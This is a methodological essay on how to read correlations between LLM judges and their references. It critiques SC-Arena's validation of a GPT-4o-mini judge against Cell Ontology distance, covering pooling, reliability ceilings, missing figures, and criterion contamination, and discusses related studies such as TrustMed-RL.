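Most studies have several questions and several systems, and a researcher can put all the answers into one list or calculate a correlation for each question. The results can even have opposite signs. Take two questions with three answers each:

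| | Distances | Judge's scores | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | -1 |
| Hard question | 6, 7, 8 | 0, 1, 2 | -1 |
| Both together | | | 0.54 |

On each question the judge gives its highest score to the worst answer. The pooled correlation is still clearly positive, because the judge gives higher scores to every answer on the easy question, where all the answers are close. Pooling answers from different systems can also produce a positive correlation. If a judge scores a strong model generously for its polished style, its scores will correlate with distance even if it can't distinguish that model's right answers from its wrong ones.

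Chen, Dong and colleagues calculate a coefficient for each question and then average the coefficients, which avoids comparisons across questions. This method needs several answers per question. With three untied answers, rho can only be -1, -0.5, 0.5 or 1, and with a single answer it is undefined.

*LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) reports both an overall rho and a within-level correlation. The study asked 42 language models to predict how well reading questions from four levels of language proficiency separate stronger students from weaker ones. For the within-level figure, the researchers ranked predictions and true values separately in each level, put the ranks on a common scale, and pooled them. This figure doesn't compare questions across levels, so a model can't score high merely by identifying each question's level. A partial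 correlation, which holds a third variable constant, is another way to deal with such effects.

The figure that matters depends on how the judge is used. Its scores have to be comparable across questions if it applies one pass mark to all of them. If it only picks the best of several answers to the same question, it just has to rank those answers correctly.

### Averaging

Averaging scores before correlating them usually raises the correlation, often by a lot. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations from before and after averaging. The team built Proactivity-Gym, a simulated environment that tests how well AI agents offer help nobody has asked for. They tested 23 configurations, each a language model combined with the software that runs it, with 90 runs per configuration. Two LLM judges, Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8-Flash, each scored all 2,070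 runs.

| What the judges scored | Agreement on single runs | Rho after averaging by configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Task capability | rho 0.92 (correctness and grounding), 0.89 (completeness and quality) | 0.999 |
| Trust | rho 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Timing | kappa 0.44 | 0.95 |

The trust scores give the cleanest comparison, with a rise from 0.86 to 0.97. The averaged capability score also includes rule-based checks, whose results are identical for both judges and raise the correlation. For timing, the judges made yes-or-no decisions about single runs, and Oh and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, so 0.44 and 0.95 are not on the same scale. Still, a kappa of 0.44 is far from the near-perfect agreement the averaged figure suggests.

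The correlation rises because averaging largely cancels the random errors in the 90 runs but keeps the real differences between configurations. Those differences were large, with average capability scores from 14 to 67 out of 100. The averaged figures are good evidence that replacing one judge with the other would hardly change the ranking of configurations. They are much weaker evidence that either judge can grade one run. Even the single-run figures may overstate that ability, since a run contains several tasks.

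Averaging does not remove errors that always go in the same direction. Gemini's mean score for correctness and grounding was 0.60 and Qwen's was 0.43, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging also does not remove errors that the two judges share. Oh and colleagues found that the judges' trust ratings mostly followed task capability and changed little when an agent did more or less than the user wanted. In a separate study with 30 people, trust fell sharply after a single such mismatch. The two judges' near-perfect agreement on trust therefore doesn't show that they measured what people mean by trust.

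The same thing happens with human references. In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) used judges of different sizes to rank 26 language models and compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from human votes. They also tested how often each judge made the same choice as a person when comparing two responses (first, second or tie).

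| Judge size (parameters) | Rho with the human ranking of models | Same choice as a person |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.82 | 42% |
| 32 billion | 0.90 | 48% |
| 72 billion | 0.88 | 50% |

A judge that disagrees with people on about half of individual choices can still rank whole models almost as people do. Rho also rose as the judges saw more prompts, while agreement on individual choices stayed level. Salinas and colleagues report that, with their prompt and this family of judges, those below 7 billion parameters did no better on either measure than a rule that always prefers the longer response, so the smallest judge's rho of 0.82 is unimpressive by that standard.

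An ontology study could do the equivalent of the middle column by averaging the judge's scores and the distances for each system, then correlating the averages. The result would support claims about which system is better, but not about whether the judge graded a particular cell type correctly.

### Unreliable scores lower the ceiling

Random error usually pulls a correlation towards zero. The amount depends on reliability, the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from real differences. As *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) explains, a reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variance is real and 30% is error. If the errors in two measurements are independent of each other and of the true values, then

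$$r_{observed} = r_{true} \times \sqrt{rel_{judge} \times rel_{reference}}$$

The true correlation can't exceed 1, so the observed correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.8 for the judge and 0.6 for a panel of human raters, the ceiling is $\sqrt{0.48} = 0.69$, even if the judge's scores differ from true quality only by random error. The formula is exact for Pearson's $r$ and a useful approximation for rank correlations.

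The ceiling can cause differences in correlation that seem to come from the judge. *Play Favorites* (2025) found higher correlations between judges and people on qualities where the human raters agreed more with each other, such as completeness and helpfulness. It concludes that the same qualities are hard for people and for models. That may be true, but noisier human ratings would lower the correlation even if the judge graded every quality equally well.

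It also changes how to read a comparison between a judge and a human. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which covers essay grading, one automatic judge had a rho of 0.481 with the average of two human ratings, while the two ratings had a rho of 0.483 with each other. The judge had an easier target, as the study points out, because the average of two ratings contains less error than one rating. The similar figures therefore don't show that the judge matches a human rater. If the raters are equally reliable and their errors are independent, a third human rater would reach about 0.56 against that average, and a perfect judge about 0.81.

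For fixed concept identifiers and a fixed release of the ontology, a program returns the same ontology distance every time. Random error enters mainly through grounding, when a person or program matches an answer to the wrong identifier. If the distances have a reliability of 0.95 and the judge's scores 0.8, the ceiling on the correlation is 0.87, well above the 0.69 for the human panel. A correlation of 0.65 would then be close to the ceiling for the panel but far below the one for the ontology.

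High reliability doesn't make the distance a good measure of quality, since a program that returns the same misleading distance every time is perfectly reliable. The ceiling assumes that errors are independent, so the observed correlation can exceed it if the judge and the reference make the same mistakes.

### P-values and confidence intervals

Papers often report a p-value next to the correlation. It is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two quantities had no association at all. For a rank correlation, researchers commonly calculate it from

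$$t = \rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers and a larger $t$ means a smaller p-value. Because $n$ is in the formula, a weak correlation in a large sample can have a tiny p-value. With 2,000 answers, a rho of 0.10 gives a p-value below 0.00001. Akoglu's example is a dataset in which two blood pressure readings correlate at 0.64, and one of them correlates with age at only 0.31. Both p-values are below 0.0001.

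*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports a rho of 0.60 between the judge and the human raters, but the p-value was 0.28 because the comparison included only five models. With 100 models, the same rho would have a p-value far below 0.001.

Testing against "no association at all" is also a very weak test of a judge. Given enough answers, a judge that can tell a B cell from a natural killer cell will pass, even if its scores for near misses are random.

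A confidence interval shows how precisely a study has measured the correlation, but the usual formulas assume that the answers are independent. If ten systems answer the same 50 questions, the study has 500 answers that may not be independent. Systems tend to make similar mistakes on the same question, and a judge that misunderstands a question may misgrade all ten answers to it. In the extreme case, where all ten systems give the same answer to each question and get the same score, there are only 50 independent observations. For a rho of 0.50, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.43 to 0.56 with 500 observations and 0.25 to 0.69 with 50.

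A clustered bootstrap accounts for this. The researcher draws whole questions at random, with replacement, keeps all the answers to each one, and recalculates rho. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. The study of reading questions used 1,000 repetitions and treated its 120 reading tasks as the clusters, because questions about the same text are not independent. In an ontology study, the natural cluster would be the question or the correct cell type. If the same systems appear throughout and the conclusion is meant to cover new systems, the systems need to be resampled too.

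### What counts as a high correlation?

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) call a correlation of 0.80 or more "very strong", 0.60 to 0.79 "strong", 0.30 to 0.59 "moderate" and 0.10 to 0.29 "weak". They tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers that three people had also graded, and required a Pearson's $r$ of at least 0.80 with the average human grade. Thirty-six judges passed.

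A judge can be consistently too harsh and still correlate well. In an illustration by Han and colleagues, a judge that scores 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1 has an $r$ of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. So their second step compared each judge's kappa with the kappas between the human graders, which averaged 0.80. Only 27 judges passed both steps. GPT-4o was among those that failed, with an $r$ of 0.82 and a kappa of 0.73.

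*Judge's Verdict* credits its labels for correlation strength to Akoglu, but they don't exactmatch any of the three schemes in Akoglu's article. A correlation of 0.7 is "strong" in the scheme from psychology, "very strong" in the one from political science and "moderate" in the one from medicine. Akoglu argues for caution and concludes that there are no absolute rules. Mate, Bushnell and colleagues (2022), in *What is with all these different correlation thresholds?*, note that researchers have applied labels such as "strong" and "very large" to anything from 0.40 to 1.00.

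Results from similar studies are a better guide, though still a rough one. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and compared correlations between judges and experts from 13 of them. The values ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. The low values came mostly from open-ended counselling and clinical texts graded on several qualities at once. Ten studies used Pearson's $r$ and three used Spearman's rho, and the tasks ranged from clinical summaries to psychosocial safety. A new judge with a correlation of 0.75 would be above the median, but this could reflect an easier task, a wider spread of answers or more consistent experts.

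All 13 studies used expert ratings as the reference, so their range is even less useful for judging a correlation with ontology distance, such as the one reported for SC-Arena. Changing only the reference can change the result greatly. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with two existing sets of human ratings. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts, which a fixed scale would label "moderate" or better, and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers, which it would label no correlation.

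Random error doesn't explain this gap, because the combined ratings of both groups were reliable and a correction for unreliability would not have removed it. The experts' ratings also predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, which suggests that the two groups were rating different things.

An ontology distance differs from an expert rating in a similar way. A perfect judge would come close to the reliability ceiling with expert ratings of correctness, but not necessarily with path length or Wu-Palmer similarity, because telling the two near misses apart doesn't raise its correlation with either measure. A very good judge can therefore have a correlation below 0.80, while judge B, which can't tell the right answer from one four links away, has 0.85 and counts as "very strong".

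## What did the SC-Arena study do, and what did it find?

The main published comparison between an LLM judge and ontology distance comes from SC-Arena, which Zhao and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They found a rank correlation of 0.62 and concluded that the judge's scores are biologically sound. The correlation shows that the scores broadly follow the ontology, but the judge's accuracy is much harder to determine, partly because the paper omits several figures readers would need.

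### The tasks and the judge

SC-Arena tests whether a language model can act as a "virtual cell", which here means identifying cells, describing them and predicting how they respond to changes. Three of its five tasks use the same 608 gene-expression profiles, which Zhao and colleagues sampled from CELLxGENE. They turned each profile into a "cell sentence", a list of gene names ordered from most to least active.

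The ontology check covers cell type annotation, where a model receives a cell sentence and names the cell type. The model may reason at length first, but it must end with its answer in a fixed format, so the judge grades only a short name. Thirteen models have scores for this task, including ten general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and three specialised in single-cell biology.

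The judge is GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For annotation, its prompt contains the correct cell type, the chain of Cell Ontology terms from the root down to that type, the tested model's answer and a rubric, but not the gene list. The researchers rescale the judge's 0-5 scores to 0-100.

Zhao and colleagues present written explanations as a main advantage of their framework, because readers can see why an answer lost points. But for annotation, the only task with an ontology check, they prompt the judge to return only the score, without an explanation.

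The models did poorly at annotation. Their average scores ranged from 12.6 to 47.3 out of 100, and C2S-Pythia, a specialised model with only 410 million parameters, scored highest. The ten general-purpose models averaged 30, or 1.5 on the judge's scale. The sample must therefore contain many clearly wrong answers, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than in a sample of near misses.

### A correlation of 0.62

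To measure distance, Zhao and colleagues looked up the Cell Ontology identifiers of the predicted and correct cell types in the Ontology Lookup Service, a search engine for biomedical ontologies. They then counted the links on the shortest path between the two identifiers. They don't state whether that path can go through a shared child or must go through a shared ancestor.

Finally, they pooled the answers from all models and calculated Spearman's rho between the judge's score and the negated distance. The result was 0.6212 (p < 0.001).

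SC-Arena interprets its results as showing that answers closer to the correct type "consistently receive higher scores" and that the scoring "faithfully aligns with biological hierarchy". It treats this as validation of its whole approach, called knowledge-augmented evaluation because the judge receives material from databases and articles.

"Consistently" is too strong for a rho of 0.62. If scores and distances followed a two-variable normal distribution with no ties, the closer of two randomly chosen answers would get the higher score about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores. Real scores on a 0-5 scale have many ties, so this is only a rough estimate. It still suggests that, for a large share of pairs, the judge and the ontology rank the two answers in opposite orders or at least one of them ties them.

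### How much of the gap is noise?

Random variation in the judge's scores could explain part of the gap between 0.62 and 1. Zhao and colleagues tested for this variation by grading the annotation task again with a new random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices. The two sets of scores had a rho of 0.907.

If we treat 0.907 as the judge's reliability and assume that the distances contain no error, the reliability formula gives a corrected correlation of

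$$\frac{0.6212}{\sqrt{0.907 \times 1}} = 0.65$$

Variation between runs therefore accounts for about 0.03 of the 0.38 gap between the observed correlation and 1. Random error could account for the whole gap only if the reliability of the distances were as low as 0.43. More than half of the variation in the distances would then be error, which would make them a poor reference for any judge.

Regrading with a new seed only reveals errors that change from run to run. If GPT-4o-mini always overrates answers that mention T cells, it will overrate them both times. A different model is less likely to share that bias. Zhao and colleagues also regraded the full benchmark with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and the two judges' scores had a rho of 0.6701, which the researchers describe as strong agreement. Replacing 0.907 with 0.67 in the formula raises the corrected correlation to 0.76, which is still 0.24 short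 of a perfect correlation, even if we count every disagreement between the judges as error.

The figure of 0.67 pools all five tasks, though, not just annotation. The general-purpose models average 30 in annotation but 69 in scientific question answering, and two judges that both score question answering higher will agree to some extent for that reason alone. Their agreement on annotation could be well below 0.67, and differences between judges would then explain more of the gap.

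The researchers also report cosine similarities of 0.89 between the two judges and 0.95 between the two seeds. These figures are weak evidence of agreement, because cosine similarity tends to be high when scores are never negative. Two unrelated sets of scores spread evenly from 0 to 5 would reach 0.68.

A third test found a correlation of 0.073 between response length and score, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the judge doesn't favour long answers. This test also pools the five tasks. A preference for length within one task might not show in the pooled correlation if another task had the opposite pattern, or if the tasks with the longest responses also had low scores. Length bias is hardly a concern for annotation, since the judge sees only the name of a cell type.

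Most of the gap between 0.62 and 1 therefore seems to come from stable differences between what the judge rewards and what the distance measures, or from mistakes in matching answers to identifiers. The paper's worked example shows signs of both.

### The natural killer cell example

Zhao and colleagues illustrate their method with the natural killer cell question, where the model's answer is 2 links above the correct subtype. They say the judge should typically give this answer 3 out of 5, but they don't show a score that it actually returned.

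The answer "natural killer cell" received a 3, but a judge following the rubric could also have given it a 5. The rubric lists a "direct parent/ancestor" of the correct type under a score of 5, and "natural killer cell" is an ancestor. The researchers may have meant that line for a 4, which would make more sense but is still higher than a 3. The description of a 3 also fits, since it includes answers that are less specific or one or two levels away.

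Siblings have the same problem. The rubric groups a "highly specific" sibling, such as a CD4+ T cell in place of a CD8+ one, with direct parents and ancestors, but gives a "reasonable sibling" a 3. One judge could therefore score the wrong natural killer subtype above the true but general answer, another could do the reverse, and the rubric would support both. The two answers are equal by path length.

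More distant ancestors create a larger mismatch. "Lymphocyte" is also an ancestor of the correct subtype, 5 links up, so it would get a top score under a literal reading of the rubric. But another line of the rubric gives less credit to general or distant answers, so the judge has to choose which line to follow. The prompt also includes an instruction to put biological and functional closeness first and use the ontology chain as support. Even a judge that followed these instructions perfectly would not reach a rho of 1 with path length.

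In the example, Zhao and colleagues also write that the judge uses definitions of the cell types and their marker genes along with the ontology path. But the printed annotation prompt has fields only for the correct type, the ontology chain and the predicted type. Any information about marker genes that the judge uses in this task has to come from its training.

The paper also gives the wrong identifier for the correct answer, CL:2000001 instead of CL:0000939. ZFIN's *peripheral blood mononuclear cell* and IGVF's *CL:2000001*, an entry in a genomics consortium's data portal, both assign CL:2000001 to a much broader group, white blood cells that have a single undivided nucleus and circulate in the blood. The paper's identifier for the model's answer, CL:0000623, is correct.

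The distance of 2 matches the right identifier. The path from "peripheral blood mononuclear cell" would be at least 3 links long, because that group includes cells that aren't lymphocytes, so the two concepts can only meet above "lymphocyte". The wrong identifier may therefore be a slip in writing up the example, with no effect on the results.

But it could also have come from the lookup, in which case other correct labels may have wrong identifiers too. A wrong identifier would distort the distance for every model's answer to that profile. Without a list of the matches, a reader can't tell which explanation is right. Zhao and colleagues could have avoided this risk by using the correct identifiers, which should come with the CELLxGENE data.

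The researchers also misinterpret depth in the ontology. To show that larger models name more specific cell types, they plotted how far each predicted type lies from the root. They treat shorter paths as more specific, but specific types lie further from the root. This makes the claim about larger models hard to check against the plot, though it doesn't affect the correlation of 0.62.

### The other four tasks

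Zhao and colleagues also compared the judge with an outside reference in each of the remaining tasks.

| Task | What the model has to produce | Outside reference | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell type annotation | a cell type, given a list of genes | ontology distance, negated | 0.6212 |
| Cell generation | a list of 200 genes, given a cell type | share of known marker genes in the list | 0.6669 |
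| Perturbation prediction | the genes that become more or less active after a genetic change | similarity to the genes that did change | 0.6057 |
| Cell captioning | a description of a cell, given a list of genes | preferences of two experts | 0.8394 |
| Scientific question answering | an answer to a question from a research article | preferences of two experts | 0.8199 |

For cell generation, the known marker genes come from the CellMarker database. The judge is supposed to receive marker genes from the same database, so it may already have the list the reference is based on. It's unclear from the paper what the judge received, because the figure that should show the cell generation prompt repeats the annotation prompt.

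Perturbation prediction uses two published experiments in which biologists altered 138 genes or gene combinations and measured the effect. The model receives a list of candidate genes and sorts them into those that become more active and those that become less active. The judge grades the model's answer against the true lists. A program also computes the cosine similarity between the predicted and true lists, which correlates with the judge's scores at 0.6057. This is lower than one might expect, since the judge had the answer key and the task has a definite answer. One possible reason is that the judge also grades the model's prediction of the cell sentence after the change, which the similarity doesn't measure.

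Captioning and question answering have no such automatic reference, so Zhao and colleagues used expert judgment instead. For each task, they sampled 30 pairs of responses from different models, and two experts independently chose the better response in each pair. These were the paper's only checks against human judgment, and they produced the highest correlations.

With 30 pairs, the estimates are imprecise. The approximate 95% intervals are 0.68 to 0.92 for captioning and 0.65 to 0.91 for question answering. The researchers don't explain how they turned choices between two responses into a rank correlation. If the experts and the judge each just picked a winner, and each chose the first response half the time, a rho of 0.84 would mean they agreed on about 28 of the 30 pairs.

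That would be good agreement, but its value depends on how hard the pairs were to judge. A response from one of the best models may be obviously better than one from the weakest, and most people and LLM judges would choose it. The rate at which the two experts agreed with each other would help show how hard the pairs were, but it is missing from the results table, although it is mentioned in the caption.

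The higher figures also don't show that the judge is better at grading captions than cell types, because the two tests differ. The caption test involved picking the better of two responses, with experts who read the text as the reference, while the cell type test involved putting thousands of answers in order, with a count of ontology links as the reference. Nobody compared the judge's annotation scores with human ratings. Zhao and colleagues describe the 0.62 as confirmation that the judge's scores "align with human intuition", but that correlation involves only the judge and the ontology.

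None of the five correlations supports comparisons between tasks, either, because each task has its own rubric and a rank correlation stays the same however strict the rubric is. The researchers mainly conclude that current models are "fluent but not faithful", since they score 60 to 70 in captioning and question answering and much lower in annotation and perturbation prediction. Part of this difference could come from harsher grading in annotation and perturbation prediction. Differences in strictness could also affect whether models reach the pass mark of 60 per task, which none did on average.

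### Figures missing from the paper

The most serious omission is that Zhao and colleagues do not report how many answers the Ontology Lookup Service failed to match, or how many entered the correlation. Thirteen models and 608 profiles give at most 7,904 annotation answers from a single run. An answer may have failed to match because the model named several cell types, invented a name or gave nothing usable.

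If the researchers dropped those answers, the correlation doesn't cover them. If they gave those answers a large default distance, the correlation probably rose, because under the rubric the judge should also score nonsensical answers zero.

For perturbation prediction, Zhao and colleagues report a rho of 0.6057 and a p-value below $10^{-138}$. With that rho, the usual formula gives a p-value that low at about 1,380 answers, which is 138 perturbations times ten models. Fourteen models have scores for this task, so Zhao and colleagues may have left out the four specialised ones. If they did the same for annotation, they used at most 6,080 answers there.

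SC-Arena also reports no confidence intervals for its correlations. This matters less for annotation than for the two expert comparisons. If the 6,080 answers were independent, the interval around 0.62 would be about 0.61 to 0.64. Answers to the same profile aren't independent, but even counting each profile only once would give an interval of 0.57 to 0.67. Several profiles may share a correct cell type, which would widen the interval further, but the correlation would still be clearly positive.

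A bigger problem is that the study pools all the answers, so part of the 0.62 correlation may come from differences between easy and hard profiles or between strong and weak models. Zhao and colleagues could check this, because up to 13 models answered each profile, but they do not report correlations within profiles or for individual models. They have released their code, so another group could rerun the benchmark and calculate both.

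They also didn't run the judge without the ontology chain. They claim that the extra material makes the grades more faithful and "significantly improves evaluation reliability", but both claims need a comparison with a judge that doesn't have it.

The comparison with text matching is similarly incomplete. Zhao and colleagues state in the introduction that their judge correlates more strongly with expert judgments than string-based measures do, but they report expert correlations only for the judge. For measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, they give each model's average score and argue that these averages are too close together, or too near zero, to separate the models.

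For annotation, average text-similarity scores rank the models in nearly the same order as the judge does. Across the ten general-purpose models, the rank correlation with the judge's average scores is 0.95 for ROUGE-1, 0.89 for BLEU-1, and 0.87 for BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare texts. These correlations are between averages over 608 profiles, so they are likely much higher than correlations for single answers would be.

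The specialised models are the exception. C2S-Pythia has the highest annotation score from the judge, 47.3, but its BLEU-1 of 23.7 is well below DeepSeek-R1's 41.6. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the specialised model learned biology without memorising the test data. It could also mean that the judge scores answers too highly when they are close but wrong. Human grades for a sample of C2S-Pythia's answers would help decide between these explanations.

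## Is the reference independent if the judge has seen the ontology?

Using ontology distance to justify trust in a judge assumes that researchers obtain the distance independently of the judge. In SC-Arena, a program computes the distance by counting links in the ontology, without a language model. But the judge's prompt contains part of the same ontology, so the scores and distances have a common source.

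The risk is criterion contamination, a link between a score and its reference that raises their agreement without making the score more accurate. For example, if a company checks an aptitude test against ratings from supervisors who had already seen the test results, the ratings will agree with the test even if the test is useless.

The effect can be written as an equation. Let $s$ be the judge's score, $d$ the closeness in the ontology (the negated distance) and $q$ the true quality of the answer:

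$$r_{sd} = r_{sq}\,r_{dq} + r_{sd\cdot q}\sqrt{(1-r_{sq}^2)(1-r_{dq}^2)}$$

Each $r$ is the correlation between the two quantities in its subscript, and $r_{sd\cdot q}$ is the partial correlation between score and closeness with quality held constant. The first term is the agreement that arises because both measures follow quality, and contamination adds to the second term.

In SC-Arena, the judge's scores correlate with ontology closeness at 0.62. Suppose closeness correlates with quality at 0.8. If the partial correlation between scores and closeness, holding quality fixed, is zero, the scores correlate with quality at 0.78. If it is 0.5, they correlate with quality at only 0.44. A researcher can't tell which case holds from the scores and distances alone.

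### The ontology in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues ask the judge to score an answer partly on its position in the chain of terms that leads to the correct cell type. The chain includes every link from the correct type up to any ancestor it shares with the answer, so it contains a large part of the distance. In the natural killer example, the over-general answer "natural killer cell" is in the chain, two places above the correct subtype, so the judge can find the whole distance by counting. "B cell" isn't in the chain, but a judge that places B cells under "lymphocyte" can still count five of the six links. For the wrong sibling, it can count one of two. The judge can therefore get the largest share of the distance from the chain when an answer is true but too general.

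When a cell type has several chains, the judge is prompted to use the one that gives the answer its best valid score. Similarly, the program that measures distance takes the shortest of several paths.

### The ontology in the rubric

Because the rubric defines several of its scores by steps in a hierarchy, a judge that follows it closely will return something like a coarse distance.

A program with no biology in it could do the same by giving 5 points for an exact match, 3 for an answer one or two links away, 2 for three or four links, 1 for five or six, and 0 beyond that. On the eight invented answers that judges A and B graded earlier, this program's scores have a rho of 0.98 with distance, which is higher than either judge's and would be the same if the ontology were wrong about every cell.

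Without the chain in the prompt, a judge that can recognise a parent or a sibling without help could still turn that relationship into the corresponding rubric score.

In their worked example, Zhao and colleagues validate the judge's "ontology-informed judgments" by correlating them with ontology distance, which is circular because the judge has already used the ontology path to score.

### The case for showing the judge the ontology

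Zhao and colleagues describe the chain to the judge as a "supporting reference", not a "rigid constraint", and ask it to consider plausible answers outside the chain. They also tell it to check the lineage before considering how specific an answer is. If the correct type is a corneocyte and the model answers "platelet", a judge that follows these instructions should give little or no credit, even though the two types are only two links apart in the hierarchy.

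The correlation of 0.62 is also evidence against simple copying, since a judge that only converted links into points would produce a much higher one. But this doesn't rule out contamination, because the correlation might have been lower without the chain.

The other defence is that a grader needs to know the subject. GPT-4o-mini is a small model, and the Cell Ontology has thousands of terms, many of them obscure. The model may well grade better with the ontology chain in its prompt, just as an examiner usually grades better with an answer key. That is a good reason to keep the chain, but it means the ontology can no longer serve as an outside reference. If the model's grades agree with the ontology, we learn that the model used the chain. Someone who hasn't used it would have to check whether the grades are fair.

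### What language models remember of ontologies

Third, the Cell Ontology is public, so a judge may have learned parts of it from its training data.

In *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of memory in four models. They gave each model a concept's name, such as "kidney development", and asked for its identifier (GO:0001822). Nobody can work out the number from the name, so a correct answer shows that the pair was in the model's training data. The test covered the Gene Ontology (gene functions), Uberon (anatomy), the shorter codes of ICD-10 (the World Health Organization's classification of diseases) and 30,000 entries from the general knowledge base Wikidata.

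| Identifiers recalled correctly | Gene Ontology | Uberon | ICD-10 | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.4% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.1% | 0.4% | 24.9% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 37.5% | 0.7% |

Recall depended heavily on how often a name and its identifier appear together on the web. Bombieri and colleagues sorted the concepts into 50 groups by this frequency and found that the rank correlation between frequency and GPT-4's accuracy was 0.98 for the Gene Ontology and 0.92 for ICD-10. These correlations are between group averages, so frequency predicts recall of a single concept less well. They conclude that the models learned the pairs mainly from articles and web pages that mention them, not from the ontology files.

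These models date from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 recalled about twice as many Gene Ontology identifiers as GPT-3.5, so these figures are probably too low for current models. The figures also don't cover the Cell Ontology or GPT-4o-mini.

A bigger limitation is that memorising identifiers is different from memorising the hierarchy. Bombieri and colleagues cite earlier tests in which language models had learned little about which concepts fall under which, but those tests also concern older models. Memorisation of the hierarchy is also much harder to test, because a link between concepts is rarely arbitrary in the way an identifier number is. A judge that treats natural killer cells as lymphocytes may have memorised the ontology, or it may have learned immunology from textbooks, as a grader should. Sometimes a judge can infer the link from the name alone, as with "mature natural killer cell".

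We can distinguish knowledge of the ontology from knowledge of biology only where curators made choices that biology didn't force on them, such as how many levels to put between two classes, or placing the melanocyte directly under "somatic cell". If a judge's scores follow such choices, it has probably learned the ontology itself. One could test this by comparing the scores with different releases, using pairs of cells whose biology nobody has revised. If the scores fit the distances in an old release better than those in the current one, that would suggest the judge is recalling the old release.

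### An ontology-based minimum score, tested on its own ontology

Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) come close to measuring contamination directly in *TrustMed-RL*. They trained a model to diagnose rare diseases in simulated consultations. An LLM judge compares each free-text diagnosis with the reference and gives 1.00 for the same disease, 0.85 for the same underlying disease with a wrong or missing detail such as the subtype, 0.50 for a correct component, and 0 for no match.

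They then set a minimum score using three disease resources, MedGen, Mondo and the rare-disease ontology ORDO. If the names are equivalent in at least two of them, the diagnosis gets at least 1.00. If the names are equivalent in only one, or if one disease is a subtype of the other, or if ORDO lists both as subtypes of the same disorder, the diagnosis gets at least 0.85. The final score is the larger of this minimum and the judge's score, so the ontologies can raise a grade but never lower it.

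To test the floor, Zhan and colleagues built 100 pairs of diagnoses from ORDO and set a target score for each pair based on how ORDO relates the two. Eight judges graded every pair three times. The table gives average scores for three of the judges, first without the floor and then with it.

| Predicted diagnosis | Pairs | Target | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
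| Synonym of the reference | 20 | 1.00 | 0.49 → 1.00 | 0.88 → 1.00 | 0.99 → 1.00 |
| Subtype of the reference | 20 | 0.85 | 0.34 → 0.85 | 0.68 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.87 |
| Parent of the reference | 20 | 0.85 | 0.34 → 0.85 | 0.68 → 0.85 | 0.82 → 0.86 |
| Another subtype of the same disorder | 10 | 0.85 | 0.00 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.85 | 0.65 → 0.85 |
| Another disorder in the same small group | 10 | 0 | 0.00 → 0.17 | 0.00 → 0.17 | 0.22 → 0.31 |
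| Unrelated disorder | 20 | 0 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

GPT-4o-mini, which is also SC-Arena's judge, was the worst of the eight without the floor, with an average error of 0.392. With the floor, its error was 0.017, which tied for the best. The error fell because the floor supplied the grades the model had got wrong, not because the model had become better at recognising diseases. As a result, the test no longer distinguished weak judges from strong ones.

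The floor also introduced errors. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini had correctly given zero to all ten pairs of different disorders from the same group. The rise to 0.17 is what we would see if the floor wrongly gave 0.85 to two of the ten.

Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their exercise is "partly a self-consistency test", because ORDO supplied both the pairs and part of the floor. They also ran a second test with a less dependent reference. Two senior physicians and two language models labelled 200 pairs on which the judges had disagreed most, and Zhan and colleagues kept the 139 pairs where at least two of the four raters, including a physician, supported the same label.

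On the ORDO pairs, the average error of the eight judges fell by 84%, from 0.148 to 0.023. On the physician-inclusive pairs, it fell by about 2%, from 0.307 to 0.299, and it rose slightly for three judges. Claude Sonnet 5, the most accurate judge on these pairs, matched the reference label 55.4% of the time without the floor and 53.2% with it.

The two percentages measure contamination only roughly, because the second set consists of unusually hard cases, on which any method would probably have helped less, and because language models contributed to its labels. Still, a gap this large suggests that most of the improvement on the first set came from testing the floor against its own source.

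Zhan and colleagues also rebuilt the judges from two other diagnosis projects, RareArena and MeDxAgent, and compared their output with the labels that each project's rules prescribe for the same 100 pairs. The RareArena judge matched on 79 pairs and the MeDxAgent judge on 88. Zhan and colleagues say that this measures fidelity to each protocol, "not diagnostic accuracy". The distinction matters because the two sets of rules conflict. RareArena's give partial credit to a broader diagnosis and none to a narrower one, while MeDxAgent's accept the narrower one and reject the broader one. Two judges could therefore follow their instructions perfectly and still disagree on every such pair.

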